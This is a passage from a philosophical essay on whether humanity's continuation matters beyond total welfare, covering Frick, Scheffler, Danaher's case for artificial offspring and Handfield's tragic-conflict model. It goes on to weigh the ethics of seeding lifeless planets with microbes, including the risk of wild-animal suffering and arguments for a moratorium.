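In the worked example, Human came first only if humanity received an enormous bonus or a composer's happiness counted for less than a twelfth as much as a human's. But people who hope that humanity will last rarely base that hope on a calculation of total welfare. Similarly, someone who wants her language to outlive her usually hasn't compared it with the languages that might replace it. Some philosophers think that such hopes give humans reasons to keep humanity going, regardless of total welfare. Whether the composers could satisfy such a hope depends on what exactly people want to last.

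### Something to preserve

Johann Frick thinks that humanity has final value, as great works of art, cultures and natural wonders do. According to Finneron-Burns, he finds humanity special for its complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and sense of history. People who recognise the value of such a thing will be disposed to protect it, but they needn't want more of its kind. In Finneron-Burns's example, a person can want to keep the Great Sphinx of Giza standing without wanting a second one.

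This lets Frick explain why the timing of happy lives could matter. Suppose the same trillions of happy people could live either all at once, followed by extinction, or in successive generations over a very long period. If extinction is bad only because it prevents happy lives, the first history is no worse than the second. Frick thinks we have a reason to make humanity last longer that isn't also a reason to increase its population at any one time.

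Handfield considers a similar pair of histories and finds neither better. In one, a population the size of New York's dies out fairly soon. In the other, a population the size of an English town like Swindon lasts far longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. If Handfield is right, Frick can't simply say that longer histories are better. He could say instead that his reason applies to people who already have humanity in their care. Someone may not mind whether medieval builders put up one cathedral that lasted a thousand years or two that lasted five hundred, and still think it wrong to let the one in her own town collapse.

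But people die, unlike the Sphinx, so Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Respect for humanity must therefore include a reason to create some people, though it is unclear how many. Frick thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not just surviving, and that this reason would presumably give way if future lives weren't worth living.

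Fanciullo, who argued that any bonus for humanity needs arbitrary limits, considers a further reply on Frick's behalf, that a future of slightly bad lives might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Similarly, neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, and one more good paper from Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater. Fanciullo answers that if the lives keep getting worse, the future must become worse than extinction at some point, and any choice of point looks arbitrary. That is true, but it is true of most comparisons between unlike things. Nobody can say exactly how long a driver taking a slightly ill friend to the doctor may stop to admire a view, but the view is still worth something.

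Frick is less clear about what the survival of humanity would require. He imagines generations that each start from nothing, without knowing that anyone came before them. The species would go on, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. He doesn't say what would be enough to preserve it, although Wallace points out that Frick counts cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children as part of what is valuable.

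If humanity has final value because of the capacities on Frick's list, the composers' civilisation does too, since the composers share those capacities. Anyone who came across it would have a reason to protect it. But a reason to protect something isn't a reason to create it. A museum that saves its paintings from a fire doesn't disrespect painting by never commissioning new ones. On Frick's view, it could therefore be wrong to wreck the composers' civilisation even if no one has a reason to help it arise.

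The value might instead belong to a particular history, as the Sphinx's value seems to. Composers who evolved separately and never heard of humans couldn't continue that history, but artificial heirs who kept human records and went on arguing about human books perhaps could. Finneron-Burns excludes such heirs by requiring human bodies. She explains why bodies matter by appealing to the kinship people feel with their own kind. Following Williams, she thinks this kinship can matter to us without having cosmic importance.

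Other reasons to continue come from the past. As Fanciullo reports, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier people made grave sacrifices for future generations, and that we would wrong them by letting humanity end and making those sacrifices pointless. Who could fulfil these people's hopes depends on what they hoped for. A woman who died fighting for her grandchildren's freedom wasn't fighting for the composers, but an astronomer who spent her life cataloguing stars for whoever came next might be happy for the composers to use her work.

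### Thirty days after your death

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from attitudes he thinks many people already have. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. Suppose you know that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects most people to feel profound dismay, and many of their projects to seem less worthwhile. Few people would say that the asteroid doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, or judge whether it is good news by weighing the joys it will end against the cruelties. A cancer researcher can happily work towards a cure that won't arrive until after she dies, but she would have much less reason to do so if nobody would be alive to take it.

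Part of the dismay would be for friends and children who would die early. To exclude that concern, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Infertility shortens no one's life, yet James describes a world of apathy and despair. Even food, music and sex lose their appeal, and the British government opens "national porn shops" to keep people interested in sex.

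Scheffler finds the core of this picture plausible and concludes that, in some respects, the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, whereas in this picture the news that no more people would be born causes a global crisis. The inference is shaky because how much a loss upsets people isn't a reliable measure of how much they value what they lose, especially when they have had all their lives to get used to one loss and no time to get used to the other. Scheffler replies that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right, but there are no such people to observe.

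Self-interest could also explain some of the despair, since the youngest people would grow old with nobody to grow their food or nurse them. Scheffler imagines that they have well-programmed caregiver robots, and thinks they would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe.

He doesn't claim that everything people value depends on the future. The last generation would still want relief from severe pain and would probably still care about their friends, and playing a game like Monopoly would be no more pointless than it is now. But if he is even partly right, a peaceful extinction would harm the last people more than it seems to. The childless generations who leave the world to the composers may be free from hunger and violence but still find little worth doing.

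Their loss of confidence wouldn't prove that their activities had lost their value, because they could be mistaken. Scheffler thinks cancer research would lose its value, but he is less sure that a historian would be right to give up a study of Bulgarian military history. He does argue that merely believing humanity would continue wouldn't satisfy most people. If someone offered them a drug that would give them this belief falsely, they wouldn't expect it to make their work worthwhile again.

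The composers couldn't use a cure for a human cancer, but they might use a human theorem if they ever found it. Scheffler considers a case in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears just as humans disappear. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival.

### Wanting what we value to last

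Scheffler thinks valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. A person can believe opera is valuable and never think about it. To value it, she must also be open to certain feelings, such as distress when an opera house closes, and see reasons to act for its sake. Scheffler thinks there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing something in this way and wanting it to last. If a man said he valued his choir but wouldn't mind if it broke up tomorrow, we would wonder what he meant.

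People often die before the things they value do, so they need others to look after those things. Traditions let one generation hand this work on to the next. Traditions, families and communities also make the future feel less foreign. Scheffler suggests that for someone who expects them to survive, the world after her death is more like a party she had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. He doubts that a new species of nonhuman persons could give people this personal connection to the future, which is part of why he thinks its arrival wouldn't seem as good as human survival. The composers would likewise be strangers to a human who thought about their civilisation, however charming they were.

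In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) concludes that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from attachments like these, not from a duty to promote the good. Greaves, who reviewed the book, is unconvinced. One of Scheffler's arguments is that we have an interest in the survival of future generations because it makes our own activities more valuable. If that means we should protect future generations for our own sake, Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque", since the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler had already rejected that reading in the book, saying that we have this interest partly because future people matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing to the fact that they matter.

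Greaves also complains that Scheffler mostly describes what people care about. If someone asks why she should worry about future generations, and the answer is that she loves humanity, she can then ask why she should love humanity. This isn't a decisive objection to reasons of love. A man may have good reason to visit his brother in hospital even if he can't give a stranger any reason to love that brother. But Greaves's question is serious for someone who doesn't love humanity, because she lacks the attachment that these reasons depend on. As Fanciullo notes, Scheffler also thinks that humanity has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to it. That gives him a possible reply to her, but it brings his view closer to Frick's.

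Wallace describes love of humanity as love for a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings throughout its history, not for a biological species alone. Wallace thinks this love gives us a reason to care about future generations as a whole, but not directly about each individual future person. It also gives some reason to worry about descendants who change too much. Most human achievements depend on the limits of human bodies and minds and might lose their value without them, just as a hundred-metre race would mean little if runners could choose their own speed.

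### Artificial offspring

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts most of Scheffler's account but denies that the people who come after us have to be human. Danaher uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings, typically robots, that perceive the world much as humans do and care about similar things, but are less fragile. One example is Lal, the daughter the android Data builds in *Star Trek*.

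Danaher starts from the premise that the "afterlife", meaning the lives of those who come after us, helps to make our own lives meaningful. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure whatever gives our lives meaning. Danaher argues that artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure the right kind of afterlife, so we have reason to create them, although other considerations might outweigh it. Danaher doesn't suggest that people stop having children, and thinks both kinds of offspring could coexist.

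Artificial offspring might be better at continuing human projects because they could pursue science without tiring and travel between stars without food or oxygen. Producing them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy. Their durability helps with an objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who compares Scheffler's view of life to a Ponzi scheme. Each generation relies on the next to make its life meaningful, so when the last generation has no successor, its life and the lives of all earlier generations seem to lose their meaning. Danaher doubts that this loss would reach back to the present, but thinks that hardier descendants would at least delay it.

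Danaher adapts Scheffler's doomsday case to show that people could care about such descendants as much as about human ones. In his version, the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. Danaher expects this to cause a similar level of despair. But Scheffler had already recognized that people may react to the doomsday case just because they are sorry for the victims. A better test would follow the infertility case, with the artificial beings all living out their time in comfort but never building any more. Some people might find this as bleak as James's novel, while others might hardly mind, and Danaher's example doesn't help us predict which reaction people would have.

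Danaher also argues that if the offspring behaved as though they were sentient, we would have no more reason to doubt their sentience than we have with other humans. But behaviour isn't our only evidence about other people's feelings, because they also have brains like ours that formed in the same way. We would lack that extra evidence for a machine designed to act like a human. If the offspring felt nothing, the future would be Silent, and anyone comforted by imagining their happy lives would be in much the same position as someone who had taken Scheffler's drug.

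Danaher grants that the fate of future generations matters, but says that for this argument "It matters because of how it affects us." Danaher is explaining why people alive now have a reason to create the offspring. Whether the offspring's lives have value once they exist is a separate question, so this isn't the benefit claim, on which they would have value only by benefiting humans. A couple may have a child partly to make their own lives more meaningful, and the child's life doesn't become worthless if that fails to happen.

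The offspring can seemingly give us this benefit only if they also matter in some other way. If a retired teacher believed that her pupils mattered only because they made her career feel worthwhile, they could not make it feel worthwhile. Scheffler reasons similarly when he rejects the self-interested reading of his view. He argues that we have an interest in future people's survival because they already matter to us.

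Still, Danaher's reason applies only while there are people whose lives the offspring can make more meaningful, and only if the offspring would carry on something those people care about. The composers in Other arise long after the last human has died and don't continue any human project, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to prefer a universe with them to an empty one, or the reverse.

### When one more generation makes things worse

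Some generation has to be the last. Handfield points out that the stars will eventually go out and the universe will become too cold and dark for life. We can only choose between an earlier extinction and a later one.

To show what the last generations stand to lose, Handfield divides the wellbeing of each generation into two parts. Private goods, such as pleasures and pains, depend only on what happens within that generation. Shared goods depend on later generations continuing its projects. If n generations exist in total, the wellbeing of generation i is

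w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where p stands for private goods and s for shared goods. When another generation arrives and looks after what the previous one cared about, s goes up.

Handfield gives no figures, but suppose that your generation has private goods worth 40 and would gain shared goods worth 20 if another generation followed. Conditions are getting worse, so the next generation would have private goods worth −50 and nobody to continue its projects.

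| | Your generation is the last | One more generation follows |
|---|---|---|
| Your generation | 40 | 60 |
| The next generation | – | −50 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

Your generation gains 20 by having children, but on the total view the outcome is 30 worse. The next generation then faces the same choice, because it could benefit by having children whose lives would also be miserable. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. If it is wrong to harm innocent people for our own benefit, and bringing people into miserable lives harms them, then continuing to have children might be forbidden.

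Partial reasons always support having one more generation, because each final generation would gain from having a successor. The philosopher James Lenman argues that, from an impartial standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference when the final generation's disappointment comes, since some generation must suffer it. Handfield adds that a benevolent outsider would also want the last generation's projects to succeed, so these reasons aren't purely partial, though they have extra force for the people whose projects they are.

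The impartial case for stopping depends on there being no better times ahead. Today, even several bad centuries might lead to many good ones. But the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth in about five billion years, people who moved to similar solar systems would eventually face the same problem, and usable energy will eventually run out everywhere. Handfield concludes that if the species lives long enough, the conflict is almost certain to arise. That seems too strong, because a small population with plenty of stored energy might live comfortably almost to the end and then choose to have no children, so that nobody would need to have a miserable life.

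The model can also include nonhuman successors, because shared goods require cultural continuity but not a shared biology. Artificial heirs who continued human projects could add a great deal to s. Handfield says that if unrelated aliens happened to produce the achievements we had hoped for from our descendants, this would add nothing to our wellbeing. The composers would therefore add nothing to s, but their own private goods would still count from an impartial standpoint.

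Belonging to humanity could also give people reasons to oppose some futures. Handfield imagines descendants who destroy the greatest works of earlier generations and replace them with hideous kitsch, while enjoying their own lives. People alive now might then have a reason of this kind to prevent that future, even if it was good from an impartial point of view. Handfield thinks this unlikely, because descendants with such hateful values would hardly count as our cultural heirs.

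### Loyalty to humanity and its limits

All these attachments allow people to favour something partly because it is theirs, which brings back the comparison with racism. A white supremacist who dreads the disappearance of his race could say, in Scheffler's terms, that he values his race, wants it to last, and would feel like a stranger in a future without it. If attachment alone justified partiality, it would also justify his partiality towards his race.

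Giving up partiality altogether would be an extreme response. Parents favour their children, and a Welsh speaker may spend her evenings teaching Welsh without thinking that it is a better language than Finnish. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and this belief can be false. That distinguishes her from a racist who feels just as strongly. A language contains jokes, poems and ways of talking to one's grandmother that are worth having, but nothing comparable comes with a skin colour. The racist usually also wants to exclude other people or keep them in a lower position.

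Humanity does well by this test if, like Wallace, we understand it as a species together with the culture it has built. But that defence, like Grau and Diamond's appeal to shared practices, makes it harder to draw the boundary around *Homo sapiens*. A human colony out of contact for a hundred thousand years might share no language, story or project with anyone on Earth. If shared culture justifies loyalty, artificial heirs who grew up on Earth may have a stronger claim to our loyalty than the colonists. Williams would presumably side with the colonists. Scheffler's view is less clear, because he thinks human survival matters to us even apart from the survival of our values.

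Families also show that partiality has limits. In line with McMahan's distinction between helping and harming, a father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons but may not frame another man's son for her crime. If he is a judge, he may not hear her case. How much he may favor her over a stranger is a matter of judgment, and so is how much humans may favor their own species. It seems permissible to save one human instead of one composer, but not instead of a million.

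People are freest to favour humans when deciding whom to create, because composers who never exist have no complaint, and much less free once the composers exist and can suffer. Loyalty to humanity is no excuse in Handfield's tragic case, because the people who would live miserable lives as a result are human themselves.

This kind of loyalty doesn't imply that other minds lack value. If asked what makes humanity so valuable, Frick would mention language, music, science and moral understanding, all of which the composers have. Similarly, a mother who thinks her son's life is precious because he can laugh and be hurt has every reason to think the same about the boy next door. If both houses caught fire, she would run to her own son first, but she wouldn't say the other boy's life was worth nothing.

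## Seeding lifeless planets: is there a duty to spread life?

Some supporters of directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of microorganisms to lifeless planets to start life there, think humans have a duty to do it. The journey would take thousands of years or more, and evolution might then need billions of years to produce anything as complex as a worm. Loyalty to humanity can explain why someone would want human music or human grandchildren to outlast her, but it can't easily explain why anyone should send bacteria to a planet that no human will ever visit. According to *SETI in vivo* (2017), nobody expects any benefit from such a project, so its only motive is that people value life. Someone who thinks that things have value only by benefiting humans therefore has almost no reason to fund it.

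This makes seeding an unusually clean, though imperfect, test of the benefit claim. Michael Mautner, a chemist who has promoted the idea since the 1970s, writes that "We have a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life". In the same statement, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010), he adds that securing this future can give human existence a cosmic purpose, and that microbes could prepare planets for people to live on. Sivula mentions two other human motives, the appeal of a difficult challenge and relief from cosmic loneliness. But apart from settlement, these benefits require only that people believe the mission will work. If they were the whole point, an empty capsule would do just as well, provided everyone believed it carried life. Mautner would presumably object to that, so his obligation must depend partly on what happens on the target planets.

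### Sails, lasers and spores

Each of Mautner's capsules would weigh a tenth of a microgram and carry about 100,000 microorganisms. Solar sails, pushed by light, would take them to young planetary systems over hundreds of thousands or millions of years. In 2010, the society he coordinates hoped to launch them by 2050.

Claudius Gros, a physicist in Frankfurt, has proposed a faster and heavier version called the Genesis project. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros, 2019) describes lasers that would push a craft of several tons to 1,000 kilometres per second, about 0.3% of the speed of light. To slow down, the craft would unfold a superconducting loop 50 kilometres in radius, whose magnetic field would push against the thin gas between the stars. It would then go into orbit and drop microscopic capsules onto the planet.

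Gros (2016) explains in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* that the craft could even make its microbes on arrival in a small robotic laboratory. The microbes would include eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up all animals and plants. Evolution on Earth took about a billion years to produce modern bacteria and roughly another billion to produce eukaryotes. Gros thinks a planet that received both could skip three to four billion years of evolution, which would matter most on planets that don't stay habitable for long. He says the project is not primarily for human benefit.

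### Sivula's case for a duty

Sivula gives the most careful argument that humans ought to do this. It has four premises:

1. Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer in another solar system.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Existential risks threaten humanity's future, and therefore its chance to seed other planets.

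He concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life to other solar systems, meaning a duty that holds unless something outweighs it.

A new star like the Sun could support life for about six billion years, and some red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can shine for trillions. Even one trillion years is nearly three hundred times the longest of Sivula's figures for Earth. He thinks the possible gain is so large that even a small chance that we are alone would justify the effort, so he doesn't need to show that life is rare.

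The fourth premise explains why the matter is urgent even with a billion years left. Humans may not last that long. Sivula cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next hundred years. If humans died out, another species would have to evolve high intelligence, learn to build spacecraft and want to use them to spread life.

None of the four premises mentions duty. Sivula derives a duty from a further assumption, stated in a footnote, that when the good we could do is great enough, we might have a prima facie duty to do it. Someone who thinks a gifted composer is free to retire can reject this assumption and still accept all four premises. She may find it harder to reject as the good gets larger and the burden gets smaller, but duties to do great good usually involve somebody who needs help. The microbes in the capsule don't need to be sent to another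 planet, and the creatures that might evolve from them don't exist.

Sivula could reply that the duty is to preserve something that already exists. He compares seeding to moving the Florida torreya, a rare tree that people in the United States have relocated as a precaution against climate change. If life on Earth will eventually end, he sees no morally important difference between moving a tree a few hundred kilometres and moving microbes several light years. The comparison is most convincing to someone who values life on Earth as a single continuing thing, as Frick values humanity. Someone who values each organism separately won't think that new bacteria elsewhere do much to help the ones that die here.

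### Who should want it

Sivula then asks how the case changes with different assumptions about value and about the galaxy. He considers three theories of value. Anthropocentrism gives final value only to humans. Strong biocentrism gives it to every living thing. What he calls weak biocentrism covers the views in between, including the view that only sentient beings matter, which many of its supporters wouldn't call biocentrism at all. He combines each theory with three possibilities about how common life is. Before he considers any objections, his verdicts are roughly these:

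| | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case |
| Weak biocentrism | Strong case | Strong case, if the microbes are likely to evolve into something that counts | Weak case |
| Strong biocentrism | Very strong case | Depends on whether more life, or more varied life, is better | Depends on the same thing |

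The anthropocentrist's row is the same throughout because the number of living planets makes little difference to humans who can't reach them. An anthropocentrist might even oppose seeding, since the money could be spent on preventing human extinction instead.

For a weak biocentrist, a galaxy full of bacteria may have almost as little value as a galaxy of bare rock. Her reason to seed disappears only if the kind of life she cares about is already plentiful. A strong biocentrist values the bacteria too, so whether she favors seeding a galaxy already full of life depends on her goal. If she only wants life to continue somewhere, it will do so without our help. If she thinks more life is always better, each newly seeded planet is an improvement. If she also values biodiversity, seeding could add new species, but it could also prevent a planet from producing its own, stranger forms of life.

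People might still have a reason to send life from Earth to a crowded galaxy if life that shares our origin has special value. Sivula calls this view originism. In *Common origins and the ethics of planetary seeding*, the philosopher Tony Milligan (2016) considers a choice between seeding a planet with microbes from Earth and with microbes from elsewhere in the solar system that may have a separate origin. He thinks we could defend a preference for the Earth microbes, but that other considerations, such as which microbes are more likely to survive, would always matter too.

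That seems about right, because the tie is so weak. Loyalty to humanity could appeal to shared languages, stories and projects, but all we share with bacteria is common descent. This might matter as a family's history matters to its members, and Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, writes of the value of preserving the story of life from Earth. But a person can care about that story without thinking that an unrelated living planet is worth less.

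Some environmental philosophers value ecosystems or landscapes as wholes, and they could support or oppose seeding. It would create new ecosystems, but it would also end the natural history of a lifeless planet, which Holmes Rolston thinks deserves respect. Another worry is that an ecosystem people had started would be a kind of fake. Sivula answers with Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel's hypothesis that an ancient civilisation sent the first microbes to Earth. If we learned that they were right, it would be surprising to conclude that rainforests and whales had less value than we thought.

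### Planets that may not be empty

If the reason for seeding is that life has value, destroying life that is already there would be self-defeating. Microbes from Earth could infect native organisms or compete with them. Sivula gives the example of rabbits and foxes in Australia, which badly damaged ecosystems that had developed without them.

Mautner replies that there is no conclusive evidence of life anywhere else, and that we could avoid any we detect. We could also choose solar systems too young to have produced it. Seeding a few hundred systems would leave the galaxy's other hundred billion stars alone. If we did hit a living planet by mistake, he says, fundamentally different organisms would be unaffected, and organisms with genes and proteins like ours might be "enriched". This last reply is far too optimistic. Different organisms can still need the same space and minerals, or die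 from each other's waste. When photosynthesis filled Earth's oceans with oxygen, many older ways of living survived only in isolated places.

Centauri Dreams raises a further problem with targeting young systems. Microbes could survive on an asteroid for millions of years before reaching a planet, and a planet that was lifeless at launch might have developed its own life by then.

Milligan would allow seeding only if we knew that the bacteria posed no significant threat. As Sivula reports, Milligan treats this constraint as a matter of degree, so we might accept less certainty if the danger of human extinction rose. That makes sense if we compare the risk of harming native life with the risk of losing the only chance to save life from Earth. But our urgency wouldn't reduce the harm to native organisms, so a rule meant to protect them shouldn't loosen very far.

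Gros more specifically suggests looking for planets where life could survive but could never have begun. Red dwarfs are much brighter for up to several hundred million years after they form than they are later, so a planet that will eventually be cool enough for life starts out extremely hot. Ultraviolet light splits its water vapour into hydrogen, which escapes into space, and oxygen, most of which stays. For planets around the red dwarf Trappist-1, one estimate puts the resulting oxygen pressure at 350 to 490 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. Reactions with molten rock would probably remove much of this oxygen, but Gros thinks several atmospheres' worth could remain on many such planets.

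Oxygen is useful to animals but may prevent life from starting. It could disrupt the chemical imbalances that the first cells probably needed, and making the components of a cell takes about thirteen times as much energy when oxygen is present. If these effects are enough to prevent life, the galaxy may contain many habitable planets that will stay sterile unless somebody seeds them. Gros presents this as a possibility that needs much more research.

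His probes would also abort the mission if they detected life from orbit. But a few underground microbes are hard to rule out, as the search for life on Mars shows. Gros also asks whether it would be acceptable to replace alien bacteria with eukaryotes. People feel no guilt about killing billions of bacteria when they brush their teeth. He suggests that if the galaxy has enormous numbers of planets with only bacterial life, our preference for complex life might justify changing a few of them. A strong biocentrist could hardly agree, and even a weak biocentrist might prefer to see what those bacteria would become on their own.

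Better telescopes and careful choices could make harm to native life much less likely, but they wouldn't address the other main objection, which applies even if the planet is sterile.

### What the microbes might become

Trout lay between 200 and 6,000 eggs at a time, and bullfrogs between 6,000 and 20,000. If the number of frogs stays roughly steady, an average pair leaves only two offspring that survive to breed. Suppose a pair produces 10,000 eggs over their lives and just one in a hundred develops far enough to feel anything. About a hundred of the offspring would still be sentient, and ninety-eight of those would die before they could breed, often from hunger, disease or a predator.

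The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2021) argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that animals on a seeded planet would probably suffer as they do on Earth. O'Brien attributes this suffering to structural features of natural selection, which would operate on any planet where life evolved. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft, explains that these features are scarcity and conflict between organisms. The draft adds that pain is a useful adaptation because it teaches animals to avoid injury, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

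On any planet where animals produce more young than the environment can support, most of the young die early. But this doesn't show that they feel much before they die, or that their deaths outweigh the survivors' enjoyment. Pain also has to be limited to be useful, since an animal in constant agony would be bad at finding food. Some researchers, including Heather Browning and Walter Veit, have defended a more positive view of wild animals' lives. According to the draft, their arguments justify uncertainty at best. That may be fair, but no one can claim more than uncertainty about animals on a planet where nothing has evolved yet.

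O'Brien also argues that those who create sentient beings owe them, among other things, a reasonable chance of flourishing. This argument doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain. Parents who planned to have a baby and then abandon it would do wrong, even if the child might turn out happy. People who seed a planet would be in a worse position, because they would die long before the first animal felt pain and so could do nothing to help it.

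Someone might object that every parent has distant descendants whom she can't help. But she can usually look after her own children and expect them to look after theirs, whereas most frogs never meet their parents. A better objection is that bacteria are so remote from the animals that might follow that we wouldn't really be those animals' creators. This would be more convincing if the animals' evolution were an accident, but Gros wants to send eukaryotes so that complex life will have time to develop.

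The draft rejects what it calls "the logger argument", that this reasoning also implies we should get rid of wild animals on Earth. We can think it wrong to conceive a child in order to abandon it without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Animals that exist generally try to stay alive, and killing them would wrong them, while leaving a planet empty wrongs nobody on it. Reducing Suffering's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* compares the decision to seed a planet to the old theological problem of why a good God would create a world with so much cruelty in it. Humans who seeded a planet would have to answer the same question.

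### A view that forbids adding life

Sivula argues that people who are unsure about the value of additional life have reason to support seeding, though this claim is hard to maintain once he discusses suffering. They may be unsure whether additional life always makes things better, does so to a diminishing extent, or makes no difference. Seeding does good on the first two views and only wastes some money on the third. He thinks this gives them reason to support it because no reasonable view prohibits creating new life, other things being equal.

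His list leaves out the possibility that additional life makes things worse. On the total view, this happens whenever the new lives contain more bad than good overall. On a critical-level view, even adding lives that are slightly worth living can make things worse. For those who accept the procreation asymmetry, the happy lives on a planet of wild animals would not count in favor of creating them, but the miserable lives would count against it. Reasonable people hold all of these views. Other things might be equal if the bacteria stayed bacteria, but the missions that Gros describes are designed to lead to more than bacteria.

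The objection is most awkward for the weak biocentrist who cares only about sentient beings. For her, nothing on the planet would have value until animals could feel, which is also when suffering would start. If she hopes for intelligent beings like the composers in Other, she has to accept a long period of animal suffering before they arrive. On Earth, more than 500 million years passed between the great diversification of animals and the first symphony.

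A strong biocentrist is in a better position because she values the bacteria themselves. She could leave out the eukaryotes and choose planets that will become uninhabitable before animals are likely to evolve. She would lose the trillions of years that make Sivula's case impressive, but would still get what she values with much less risk. Gros's oxygen planets reduce the danger to native life, but red dwarfs last so long that anything that goes wrong there could continue for longer than almost anywhere else.

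Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, wants people who care about the far future to take environmental values seriously as well as human ones. But he recognises that suffering could turn spreading life from a supremely good project into a moral disaster. He mentions the reply that a galaxy with life might be better as a whole even if it contained more suffering than happiness, though he thinks this will persuade only those who give life itself a very high value. In a passage that the unsigned draft quotes, he warns that it could be reckless to risk vast amounts of a "known bad", suffering, to promote a merely "plausible good".

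### The odds a launch would need

Let V be the value of a successful mission, and suppose that a failed one, which creates a planet dominated by suffering, is k times as bad as success is good. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of launching is

pV − (1 − p)kV

Seeding a planet has positive expected value only if p, the chance of success, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is how bad failure is relative to how good success is. If failure is as bad as success is good, k is 1 and p must be more than one half. If failure is nine times as bad, p must be more than nine tenths. The calculation can leave out missions whose microbes die, because their only effect is the cost of the launch.

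The threshold doesn't depend on V, because making the future a thousand times longer multiplies the possible good and the possible harm equally. Sivula argued that the gain from seeding is so large that even a small chance of it would be enough to justify it. That is correct if the worst result is a waste of money, because a large enough V will exceed any fixed cost. But if the harm can grow along with the good, a large V makes the decision more important without giving a reason to favour seeding.

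The value of k depends partly on ethics. For a strong biocentrist who gives suffering little weight, k might be 0.01, and a 1 per cent chance of success would be just enough to justify seeding. Someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can make up for certain kinds of agony will set k far higher than 9. Negative utilitarians can't use the formula, because for them success has no positive value. The value of p is hard to estimate because nobody has observed a biosphere other than our own.

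### Reasons to wait

So far the comparison has been between launching and never launching, but humans can also postpone the decision. If we wait and later conclude that we should have launched, we can usually still do so, but once we launch the microbes, we can't call them back. According to the unsigned draft, a successful biosphere might be even harder to remove than Earth's, because its designers would have chosen organisms for their ability to survive.

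Waiting is risky because humans might die out first. Suppose that success is worth V and failure is worth −kV, that the chance of success is one half, that research over the next century would tell us for certain whether a mission would succeed, and that Ord is right about the one-in-six risk. Launching now is worth 0.5V − 0.5kV. Waiting is worth five sixths of 0.5V, or about 0.42V, because we would launch only if we survived and the research showed that the mission would succeed. Waiting is therefore better whenever k is more than one sixth, so the possibility of failure could justify a delay even if failure were much less bad than success is good. However, the research might take far longer than a century or never settle the matter.

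Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, reach a similar conclusion and call for a temporary moratorium. They compare two theories, which they treat as opposite ends of a range. Under biocentrism, more life is better, and spreading it also protects it against extinction on Earth. Under welfarism, the welfare of sentient beings is what matters, so creating them is good only if their lives are good. In a separate summary, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg says that he leans towards one theory and Soryl towards the other, but they agree about waiting. Sandberg describes the danger as turning a dead but peaceful planet into a "suffering machine".

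They also estimate how much would be lost by waiting. Centauri Dreams reports that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies, containing around a billion potentially habitable planets, permanently out of reach each year. This is a tiny part of the total. If a billion galaxies are still within reach, waiting a thousand years would lose about three in every million. Probes travelling at a three-hundredth of the speed of light could never have reached those galaxies.

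The case for acting together is that seeding could become cheap enough for many groups to do alone. Soryl and Sandberg think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough. One hardy species of bacterium, when dried and frozen, can survive as much radiation as Earth's natural background delivers in hundreds of millions of years. Sandberg expects that small countries and rich individuals will soon be able to afford a mission. If twenty groups could each launch one, and each had only a 5 per cent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 64 per cent. The other groups couldn't undo what it did. Soryl and Sandberg therefore want the pause to cover the development of the technology, at least until there is a clear strategy for using it without risking suffering on an astronomical scale.

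Centauri Dreams doubts that worries about suffering would stop anyone who seriously wanted to seed a planet. It argues that all life involves suffering, and we still choose to live. Most people do, but they choose for themselves, after having lived for a while. A tadpole that starves in its first week has no such choice, and our contentment is poor evidence about its life.

Sivula himself thinks humanity should hold off for now. He thinks the case for seeding would be robust if we were confident that life is rare, that the microbes wouldn't threaten life elsewhere and that suffering wouldn't dominate on the planets we seeded. These conditions concern what we would need to know before the value he sees in life could give us a duty to launch, and they don't reduce that value.

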